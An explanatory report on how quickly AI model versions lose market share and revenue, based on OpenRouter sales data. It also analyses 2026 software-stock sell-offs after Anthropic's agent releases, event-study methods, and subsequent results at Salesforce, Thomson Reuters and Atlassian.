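Customers may have reasons to stay with a model even after a rival matches its test scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how soon they leave, using more than two and a half years of sales on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Leading models there typically lost half their share of spending within about three months. Anthropic's models also lost share, but the company was the biggest seller for most of the period studied.

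### Sales on OpenRouter

OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every major lab. Customers pay the lab's list price plus a small fee, and can switch models by editing one line in their software. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, then divided that by the total for all paid versions to get its revenue share.

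A *version* here is one fixed set of weights sold under one name. When a lab releases a new model, it usually keeps selling the old one for a while, and the two count as separate versions in the study. Because its weights are fixed, the old version answers as well as it did at release. If it loses share, the likely reason is that customers now have better alternatives. Slower service could also drive them away, but controlling for changes in speed, price and the number of companies hosting the model barely changed the results.

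The study's main findings are about *frontier versions*, those that ranked in the most capable tenth of all versions on sale when they arrived.

### Half the share in twelve weeks

Customers need a few weeks to connect a new model to their software, so Zhang and colleagues measured each version's decline from its fourth week on sale. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of that point and three quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of its original share left.

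They also estimated a single average rate of decline, 0.070 a week. At that rate, the fraction of the share left after *t* weeks is

e^(−0.070*t*)

so a version loses just under 7% of its remaining share each week.

| Weeks since the fourth week on sale | Share left at 0.070 a week | Share left for the median frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Slightly more than half |
| 12 | 43% | 50% |
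| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 26 | 16% | Less than a quarter |
| 52 | 2.6% | About 4% |

Compared with the formula, the median version lost share more slowly for the first twelve weeks, faster for the next eight, and more slowly after that. The constant rate is a convenient summary, but it slightly understates how durable old versions usually are.

How quickly a model loses customers also depends on what they use it for. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share of tokens halved in nine weeks. It took 19 weeks in finance, 22 in legal work and 29 in role-play, and in translation the share didn't fall during the first year. A coding agent built on a weak model fails at jobs that a better model could finish, so its owner has a strong reason to switch, while someone who translates product manuals may already be satisfied with their current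 model.

Zhang and colleagues looked at 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter, and found that old versions lost share because the same applications switched away from them, not because those applications lost business to newer applications. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and its share of that application's use peaked after about four weeks.

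### Why an unchanged model loses customers

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard economic model of demand. Each customer compares the available versions by capability and price. Customers also have personal tastes, such as liking how one version writes, which are treated as random. Each version's overall appeal is a number that rises with its capability and falls with its price. Its market share is that number divided by the total appeal of everything on offer.

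A model can lose market share without getting any worse. Suppose three equally good models each have a third of the market, and one lab replaces its model with a slightly better one that has twice the appeal. Total appeal rises from three units to four, so the new model now has half of the market and the other two have a quarter each.

Customers are very sensitive to capability. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the capabilities of paid models vary. They estimate that a version one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise identical one sells about fifteen times as much. An advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to double a model's appeal, as in the example.

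If all the alternatives improve at the same pace, a fixed version loses share at the rate

*θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

where *θ* is customers' sensitivity to capability, *s* is the version's own share, and *g* is the yearly growth in the capability of the alternatives. The middle term is there because only the part of the market outside the version is improving. If rivals improve at different speeds, the formula uses an average of their growth rates that gives more weight to those with larger shares.

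For a typical frontier version, *θ* is 2.74, *s* is 0.016 and *g* is 1.03. The formula gives a rate of 2.78 a year, which would leave the version with about 6% of its share after twelve months. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 28 frontier versions that were still on sale about a year after release. These lost share to other products at a rate of 2.56 a year, so the formula was only 8% too high. But versions that labs withdrew earlier had declined faster. The average rate for all frontier versions is 0.070 a week, or 3.6 a year, which is well above the formula's result.

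A better test of the formula is to compare markets where shares fall quickly with those where they fall slowly. Customers' estimated sensitivity to capability was 3.0 in programming, around 2 in most other uses and 0.5 in trivia. Across twelve uses, the predicted rates of decline were about right on average, even for versions released after the period used to estimate the sensitivities. Predictions for single uses could be far off, though. Shares in programming fell 1.4 times as fast as predicted, and shares in translation did not fall at all, although the formula predicted a loss of about 3% a week.

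It also suggests what would happen to a lab that stopped releasing models while its competitors continued. If the lab started with 27% of the market, its share would decay at a rate of about 2.1 a year, leaving roughly an eighth of the original share after one year.

### Who takes the lost share

Newer versions from other labs took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. Newer versions from the same lab took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with a lab they already use. Price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

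To get these figures, Zhang and colleagues had to assume that some versions keep a constant appeal, and they chose those that had been on sale for at least 26 weeks at an unchanged price. If that group's combined share falls by 5% in a week, the total appeal of the market must have risen by about 5%, and they attribute the rise to whichever versions gained. The result is fairly robust to the choice of minimum age. With minimums from 12 to 45 weeks, the part of the loss due to rivals stays between 76% and 90%. It drops to 53% with a minimum of a year, but very few versions are old enough for that calculation.

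A more direct test is inconclusive. A version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release. Comparable rivals appeared more than once every two weeks, so customers were still moving to the previous one when the next arrived. The study is therefore good evidence of who gained, but it can't show how much any particular release took from a competitor.

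A model can lose market share quickly. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of all spending on paid models at OpenRouter. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of that share, although Anthropic never changed the older model's price. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably took much of the business.

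More often, a model loses its customers to rivals gradually. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of spending, but its share fell in steps as competing models came out and was below 1% a year after its launch.

### Prices fall through new models

Customers can now buy a given level of capability much more cheaply than a year ago, but usually by switching to a different model. Zhang and colleagues estimated week-to-week changes in model prices, holding capability, speed and other features fixed. They found that prices fell by 71% a year, so quality that cost $10 in one January would cost $2.90 the next.

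List prices of models already on sale fell by only 14% a year if every model counts equally, and rose by about 11% if heavily used models count for more. The rise came mainly from Google and DeepSeek, which each raised a low introductory price once a model had become popular. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, since many of them spent the savings on better models.

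Even DeepSeek's R1 didn't start a price war on OpenRouter. According to Taboga, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when it came out in January 2025, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Yet Zhang and colleagues found only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models in the eight weeks from R1's release, and five of those were DeepSeek's own.

These are list prices, and large companies negotiate. Anthropic's contractual discounts, for example, reduce what large customers pay even when the list price stays the same.

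Prices per token can also mislead because some models use more tokens for the same job. In Taboga's example, Kimi K3's output tokens cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5's, but running a standard set of tests cost 43% as much because Kimi K3 used more tokens.

### A small share of a much larger market

A model version can lose over 90% of its market share in a year without losing much revenue if the market grows fast enough. A version with 12% of a market worth $10 million a month earns $1.2 million a month. If its share falls to 1% while the market grows to $120 million a month, it still earns $1.2 million.

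Total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Among the 28 versions still on sale at the end of their first year, the median version's revenue was only 8% lower than in its fourth week.

The 8% figure is probably too optimistic for the industry. It leaves out versions that had already gone, and the fall is 39% under a slightly different definition of the frontier. OpenRouter may also have grown faster than the labs that sell through it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that total revenue grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. Relative to a market growing at those rates, the median version would have lost 67% to 78% of its revenue.

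Anthropic's own accounts suggest a smaller loss of customers for its models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), so it grew at least as fast as OpenRouter.

Most of a model version's income still comes early. Labs typically announce a version's retirement eleven months after its release, and by then it has earned 88% of the revenue it will ever earn on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues also divided the labs' reported total revenues among their versions, and found that the median version's lifetime revenue equaled only about five months of sales at its fourth-week rate.

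A frontier training run costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion. To repay that from its own sales, a model version would have to reach a sales rate of about $300 million to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. Labs can manage with less because they often build several versions on one training run, and the methods and data they develop for one model also help with the next.

### The maker outlasts its models

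Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026 for which the study compares developers. Its share of revenue ranged from a third to two thirds. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated only briefly, so no single version could have kept Anthropic in the lead. But Anthropic released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that period, so customers who left an old Claude model often had a new one to move to.

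PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than twice that amount. Most of its revenue comes from recent models, so a model from early 2025 contributed almost nothing to that quarter, but some of that model's customers were surely paying for newer ones.

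Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a lab's lead in capability lasts. They found 47 releases that clearly improved a lab's position against the leading five. On average, the lab was 0.51 standard deviations ahead just after the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The lead halved in about nine months, within the six to twelve months that PitchBook estimates for benchmark leads.

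In one study, the extra revenue from releasing a powerful agent showed no measurable decline within a year, though the margin of error is wide and it may have declined somewhat. Still, a lab's lead in sales seems to outlast its lead in capability, provided it keeps releasing models. The timing of releases therefore matters, and the study models it separately.

### Token share and spending share

The four leading American labs have lost a great deal of ground on OpenRouter by one measure. Taboga added up weekly token use for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

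| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US labs, trillion tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The American labs' share hardly moved in the year after R1, then fell by 39 percentage points in six months. Use of their models still rose nearly fortyfold over the eighteen months. It almost tripled even in the last six, but use of open-weight and other models grew much faster. Customers may have moved existing work to cheaper models or found new work that wasn't worth doing at the American labs' prices, and the totals are consistent with either.

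A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed at most 47% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for 83% of spending on paid models.

The same could be true of the four labs in July 2026. At the mid-2025 average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, labs with 23% of tokens would take about 71% of spending. The real figure for July could be quite different, because prices had changed, and some of the other models were free while others, such as Kimi K3, were fairly expensive. But the fall to 23% of tokens doesn't mean the American labs lost three quarters of the market's revenue.

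Anthropic's long run as OpenRouter's biggest seller is based on spending data that end in May, so it provides little evidence about the last part of the fall.

### Customers who don't use OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. All the sales in Zhang and colleagues' data add up to about $2.9 billion at list prices, roughly as much as Anthropic took in every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The marketplace attracts software developers who want to be able to switch. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and everyone who uses a lab's own product, such as ChatGPT.

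Users of a lab's own product often don't choose a version. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, most of the traffic moves to the new model at once. The old version loses users faster than it would on OpenRouter, but those users stay with OpenAI.

Large companies probably switch more slowly, because they have to test a new model and change the systems around it. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the best public evidence on them. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, including about 250 that had brought in at least $10 million. But 80% of first-half revenue depended on usage, Franzen reports, so many customers can cut their spending without cancelling.

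Whether switching models is worth the trouble depends on how much the customer spends. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In the third quarter, these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. Such a company could save very little by switching, perhaps less than it would spend on testing the replacement.

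The biggest customers have much more to gain from switching. Fried reports that the top five accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, which is enough to justify paying a team to compare models. Zhang and colleagues also expect high-volume buyers to switch soonest, since they recover the cost within weeks. A large part of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from the customers with the strongest reasons to switch, though they can also use the threat of leaving to get a discount and stay.

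This dependence has lessened since 2025, when two customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites a Reuters report on a leaked draft of the prospectus. Anthropic didn't name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let users switch to other labs' models, such as GPT or Gemini, from a menu. If they were right, Anthropic could lose much of the business without either company deciding to leave.

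Anthropic may not want to keep some of its revenue. The company estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fried says some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation.

The evidence on loyalty seems most contradictory in coding. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54% and expects its customers to stay even when a rival has a better model. On OpenRouter, however, model versions lose share fastest in programming. Both can be true if companies keep Claude Code while Anthropic replaces the model inside it every few months. PitchBook's argument would be in doubt only if companies began to replace Claude Code as readily as OpenRouter's customers replace models.

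So far, businesses have been joining Anthropic faster than they leave. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, Axios reported, using data from Ramp. Ramp provides company cards and expense software, so it can see which suppliers its clients pay. A company that starts paying Anthropic may keep paying OpenAI, so the figure doesn't show how many switched. It also doesn't measure how much customers spend.

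The third quarter, when Claude models were supposedly behind, was a partial test of customers' loyalty. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold that quarter. Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer, so weaker models may explain only part of the slowdown. If they did cause it, they slowed growth but didn't reduce total sales, at least in that quarter.

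## How share prices moved when new agents and models came out

Share prices are the quickest evidence of how a release affects other businesses. Investors can sell a firm's shares the day an agent comes out, but many software customers pay a year or more in advance, so a firm that is losing customers to the agent may not see its sales fall for some time. However, share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong.

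### The Claude Cowork sell-off

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on 12 January 2026, and software shares fell within a week. Semafor and The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* both link the fall to the launch and to early users' enthusiasm.

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added 11 free plug-ins that adapt Cowork to jobs such as sales, financial analysis, marketing and legal review. The company presented them as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026). CNN (2026) reported that investors feared the plug-ins would compete with software companies' own research and data analysis products.

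The big fall came on Tuesday 3 February. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost nearly 20%, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 16%, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. RELX, which owns the rival database LexisNexis, and the financial data company FactSet fell by more than 10%. Most of these stocks partly recovered on Wednesday, Good Morning America reported, but all were still below where they started the week.

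On Thursday, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which can run teams of agents on one project and which the company recommended for financial research. FactSet shares fell another 10%, and shares of S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq also dropped sharply. OpenAI released a new coding model the same day, so Opus 4.6 may not have caused all of the declines.

On 20 February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which finds flaws in software and fixes them after a person has reviewed the change. Shares in security software companies fell, although Google and OpenAI already had similar tools. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) cites a Reuters report that IBM's shares had their steepest daily fall since 2000 on 23 February, after Anthropic said that AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on.

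The next day, Anthropic announced plug-ins that work with established software products instead of bypassing them. It had developed some of the plug-ins with the companies concerned, including FactSet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). VentureBeat lists LegalZoom among the services that Claude could now connect to. Investors had sold shares in both companies on 3 February, when the agent was expected to replace them. Software shares jumped after the announcement but didn't make up their earlier losses.

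The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names a widely read post by the firm Citrini Research as a catalyst for the sell-off, in addition to Anthropic's releases.

### Why the reported losses differ

Reported losses ranged from $285 billion to $1 trillion, mostly because the reports covered different periods. The $830 billion in the table comes from ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, which cites Reuters, and the other figures come from *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

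| Period | What fell | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | S&P software and services index | 4%, or more than $285 billion |
| 3 February | JPMorgan's software index | 7% |
| Six trading days, ending in the first week of February | S&P 500 software and services index | $830 billion |
| 12 January to 23 February | S&P software and services index | 25% |

The two S&P indices are probably the same one under slightly different names. If a 4% fall cost $285 billion, the index was worth about $7 trillion, and $830 billion was nearly 12% of it. ITPro reports the $830 billion loss alongside a fall of "nearly 5%", which probably covers only part of the six days. Six trading days don't fit into one week, so the run of losses must have begun by 30 January, when Anthropic released the plug-ins, and perhaps earlier.

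Nolan gives no index or period for the "trillion-dollar" headline. But on the same rough basis, a 25% fall from 12 January would be more than $1.7 trillion, so the total loss probably passed $1 trillion at some point in those six weeks.

### Whether investors overreacted

An agent can threaten a software firm by helping customers build their own version of its product. It can also use the product in place of people, which hurts a firm that charges per user. Customers are then less likely to stay with the product out of habit, because an agent can learn an unfamiliar program faster than a whole staff can.

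Investors had at least one example of a company replacing paid software with its own. In December 2025, Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wrote that the company had stopped using Sanity, a system for managing web pages, and built its own. Cursor saved tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Sanity replied that its product also helps people work together, which Cursor's version couldn't easily do.

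Many analysts thought the fall went too far. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush pointed out that large organisations can't move ingrained ways of working to a new tool overnight. The research firm Gartner thought Cowork might disrupt individual tasks but would not replace the applications that run a company's critical operations. SmartBrief's *Claude Cowork spooks software investors* defends Thomson Reuters in particular. The company's Westlaw database of case law is large, current and verified, and a model without access to such a database may invent precedents. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* adds that a model can't easily replace products that depend on regulatory approval, on having many other users, or on handling customers' payments.

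These are good reasons to expect slow change, but they don't show that the fall was a mistake, because a share's price also depends on profits that are decades away. In a simple model of share prices,

price = next year's payment to shareholders / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a software firm will pay a dividend of $4 a share next year. Investors require a return of 9% a year and expect the dividend to grow by 5% a year forever, so the share is worth 4 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $100. If they cut their growth forecast to 3.7%, the share is worth about $75, even though the firm hasn't lost any customers. The price falls just as far if they still expect 5% growth but require a return of 10.3% because they are less sure of the firm's future.

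So a 25% fall shows that investors' expectations became worse or less certain, but not how many sales they thought the firms would lose, and certainly not that the firms had lost any. Gartner could be right about the next few years and the sellers right about the 2030s. (What software firms actually sold afterwards is a separate question.)

The analysts' case seems strongest for the security firms. Google and OpenAI already had similar tools, so investors learned little from Anthropic's release about what AI could do, though they did learn that one more well-funded company wanted the business. The case is weaker for firms whose product is mostly a convenient way to enter and display a customer's own data.

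Displacement by new technology eventually shows up in company accounts. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compared the technology that firms describe in their annual reports with other firms' patented inventions. Firms that scored higher on its measure of displacement had significant declines in profits, revenue and employment. Investors were therefore right to take the threat seriously, but this doesn't show that they correctly identified the threatened firms in February.

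### How an event study works

Software shares can also fall because of a war, a rise in interest rates or bad news from one large company. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves the market.

The researcher first takes a period before the news, often about 100 trading days, and estimates how a share usually moves with a market index:

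expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift. Putting the index's actual return on the day of the news into this formula gives the return that the share would probably have had without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If the event lasts several days, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns.

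After DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, Nvidia fell 17.0% between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%, according to Taboga. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the index and has no drift, its expected return was 2 × −1.5%, or −3.0%, and its abnormal return was −17.0% − (−3.0%), or −14.0%. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the S&P 500 again fell 1.5% but Nvidia fell only 4.6%, so the same calculation gives an abnormal return of −1.6%.

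The result depends on which index is used. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 9.1% in the first case and 5.8% in the second. If Nvidia normally moves in step with it, the abnormal returns are −7.9% and +1.2%. Nvidia does better on this measure because it is compared with other chipmakers, which R1 also hurt. Nvidia is also part of both indices, so its own fall lowers the benchmark and makes the abnormal return too high.

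Choosing the date to measure from also takes judgment. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but investors reacted mainly after the first usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. A study of the two days after the release would have missed almost all of the fall in share prices.

### What studies of AI releases have found

The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), covers ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It scored firms by how far AI could do their workers' tasks, then tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in high-scoring firms and shorted low-scoring ones. The portfolio earned 5% in two weeks, according to the paper's abstract, and the effect was stronger among firms that owned a lot of data. Firms' profits and demand for workers after the release also supported the idea that AI was replacing labour.

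Schubert distinguishes the core tasks that an employer mainly pays a worker to do from supplemental ones. AI is more likely to replace the worker if it can do the core tasks, and may make the worker more valuable if it can't, Schubert explained in remarks published by the Atlanta Fed (2026).

Exposure to AI seems able to push a firm's share price either way, depending on whether AI replaces something the firm buys or something it sells. A company with many office workers could gain from ChatGPT by needing fewer of them. Thomson Reuters has office workers too, but Cowork also competes with its products.

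Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, inferred each firm's exposure to AI from its share price, without judging its workers or products. They used records of 380 trillion tokens from the model marketplace OpenRouter to calculate how fast AI use grew each week. They estimated how closely each firm's shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks. They compared the fifth of firms whose shares followed it most closely with the fifth whose shares followed it least, around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

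From the day of a release by one of the five leading developers to five trading days later, the most exposed firms' shares outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7 percentage points. Adjusting for other characteristics that tend to affect returns, such as firm size and recent share performance, reduces the difference to 0.9 points, which is only weakly significant. The response to 36 releases from other developers was smaller. In weeks without a release from the five leading developers, the most exposed firms were ahead by only about 0.3 points, so the leading developers' releases do seem to matter.

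The timing is less clear. The gap between the two groups begins to open before the release. Investors may be hearing rumours or seeing early versions, but a rise after one release can also look like anticipation of the next. Borri and colleagues followed each of the 29 releases from five trading days before it to ten days after. Those windows add up to 464 trading days in a sample of about 540, so many of them must overlap or nearly touch.

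The study also provides little evidence about which businesses suffer. Among large American companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin had the highest exposure, and the travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy were near the top. The vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest, and the chip designer AMD was not far above it. The average for technology firms was close to zero. Each estimate is based on only 13 weekly returns, so some of this ranking is probably due to chance.

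Gong's study is much smaller but is about an agent. It covers 31 firms around 24 February, when Reuters reported IBM's fall. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or modernising old software. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment firms that may still run such software. The other seven are large software and infrastructure firms, whose average return is the benchmark.

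| Period | Firms that service old software | Banks, insurers and payment firms |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 23–25 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 19–27 February | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Most of the fall in the three-day period happened on 23 February, which matches the date of IBM's record fall. Without that day, the service firms' abnormal return is only −0.9%. This suggests that the event Gong chose was largely a report of something investors had already reacted to. IBM alone could also account for much of the average, because the group has only eight firms.

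The benchmark is a problem too, because it includes Salesforce and Intuit, two of the companies that Anthropic announced connections with on 24 February. That news lifted their shares, which would have made the service firms look worse by comparison. If software shares fell along with IBM on 23 February, the study also understates how far the service firms fell that day.

The banks' result is harder to explain, since cheaper modernisation should save them money. Investors may have worried about the cost and disruption to banks of changing their systems, or sold bank shares for unrelated reasons. The exercise, which Gong calls exploratory, is reasonable evidence that investors sold shares in IBM and its peers because of Anthropic's announcement, but weak evidence on the size of the effect.

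### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared how investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3. Taboga did not subtract the price changes expected from the market's overall movement, so the figures in the table are not abnormal returns.

| Shares or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
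| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3 came out, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga explains that investors learned about the cost of making AI from R1 and about the number of companies selling it from Kimi K3.

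DeepSeek reported that training R1's base model had cost about $5.6 million in computing, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 cost about $294,000, according to a later account. By comparison, estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted them. But if they were even roughly right, labs might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. R1 was also far cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1-preview.

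Kimi K3 offered no such saving. It cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run than with Sol. The tests cost almost four times as much as with xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. Investors therefore had little reason to change their forecasts of chip demand, but customers gained another supplier of near-frontier models at roughly the going price. The added competition was worst for labs similar to Moonshot, such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until then. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses, hardly fell.

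Meta's shares also fit this explanation. Meta buys huge numbers of chips, so it stood to gain if AI became cheaper to produce, and its shares rose after R1. The shares fell after Kimi K3, which added a competitor without giving Meta a cheaper way to build models.

The comparison is weaker for MiniMax and Zhipu AI because they had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them just as badly. Nvidia's very different falls are better evidence because they involve the same company.

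Other news also affected share prices in both periods. Companies were reporting earnings in both, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not try to separate these effects from those of the models. The war could easily explain part of the fall in the S&P 500 or Nvidia, but it is hard to see why it would make Zhipu AI fall 35% and Alibaba less than 1%.

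The reaction to R1 also shows how wrong investors can be when they revise their expectations. Nvidia's quarterly sales still nearly doubled in the year to April 2026.

Falls in listed shares leave out gains at unlisted companies. Anthropic was unlisted in February 2026, as was Moonshot in July, so some of the value lost by software firms and Zhipu AI may have moved to the labs that had alarmed investors. The only July prices for Anthropic and OpenAI came from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people trade, and these fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, or a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

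## What happened afterwards to software firms, spending and hiring

Investors sold software shares in February 2026 because they expected agents to take software firms' business. By the autumn, sales at some of the most exposed firms were still growing. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-service software, and Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, charge largely per user. Thomson Reuters had been one of the biggest losers in the sell-off.

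| Company | Quarter ended | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Company's own forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 31 October | 13% | 8–10% in the next quarter |
| Thomson Reuters | 30 September | 10% | About 9.5% for 2026 |
| Atlassian | 30 September | 24% | About 13.75% for the year to June 2027 |

The best evidence on renewals comes from Thomson Reuters. Recurring revenue, mostly subscriptions, makes up 88% of its sales and grew 9%, which would be very hard to achieve if many customers were cancelling. Sales to lawyers also grew 9%. The company's news agency grew faster, partly because AI developers paid to train models on its articles, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026). The higher sales forecast for the year in the same report is weak evidence of rising demand, because it leaves out the printing business and the company did not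 change its growth forecast for its three main divisions.

Salesforce's 13% sales growth includes $470 million from Informatica, a data company it bought in November 2025, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, sales grew by about 8.5%. The forecast of 8–10% growth for the next quarter is therefore less of a slowdown than it looks, because most of the year-earlier quarter will also include Informatica's sales. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the shares still fell more than 10% after hours because analysts had expected a higher forecast.

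Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the accounts that customers buy for their staff "durable" and told analysts that contracts were getting longer. Contracted revenue due within twelve months rose 14%, and total contracted revenue rose 10%, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). These figures imply that contracted revenue due after that rose only about 6%. Customers may be staying for now but hesitating to commit for longer, though the 6% figure also depends on when large contracts come up for renewal.

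Atlassian's shares jumped more than 30% in August on strong cloud sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026), and dropped in November on the forecast in the table. Growth would have to slow to 10% or 11% for the rest of the year to match that forecast. Customers are leaving the version of Atlassian's software that they run on their own computers, and the company expects sales of that version to fall by about 16%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026). This accounts for part of the slowdown and has little to do with agents.

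Share prices have recovered as well. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 software index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, but was up 5% for the year by 6 October. Shares in the security firms CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had at least doubled in 2026, although security shares had fallen in February when Anthropic released a security tool. Chip shares were up 87.5%. By late November, software and chip shares had performed about equally well since January, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times column in Arabic. Unless the column uses different indices, chip shares must have fallen a long way between October and late November.

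Several analysts told Jose that the fears had been overdone. Software firms have had one good year of sales, but Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running and AI coding may become a bigger threat to them.

### Why charging per user is vulnerable

Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of its 100 customer service staff to use a support program, or $120,000 a year. If AI agents allow 60 people to handle the same number of requests, the company needs only 60 accounts, and its bill falls to $72,000 a year. The software firm loses 40% of its income from that customer, even though the customer is satisfied and still renews.

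To get the money back, the software firm could raise its price per user by two thirds, which might drive the customer away. It could also charge for what the agents do. At 400,000 requests a year, a fee of 12 cents each would replace the missing $48,000. But the customer can then compare that fee with the cost of doing the same work with Claude or GPT, which was harder when it paid per user.

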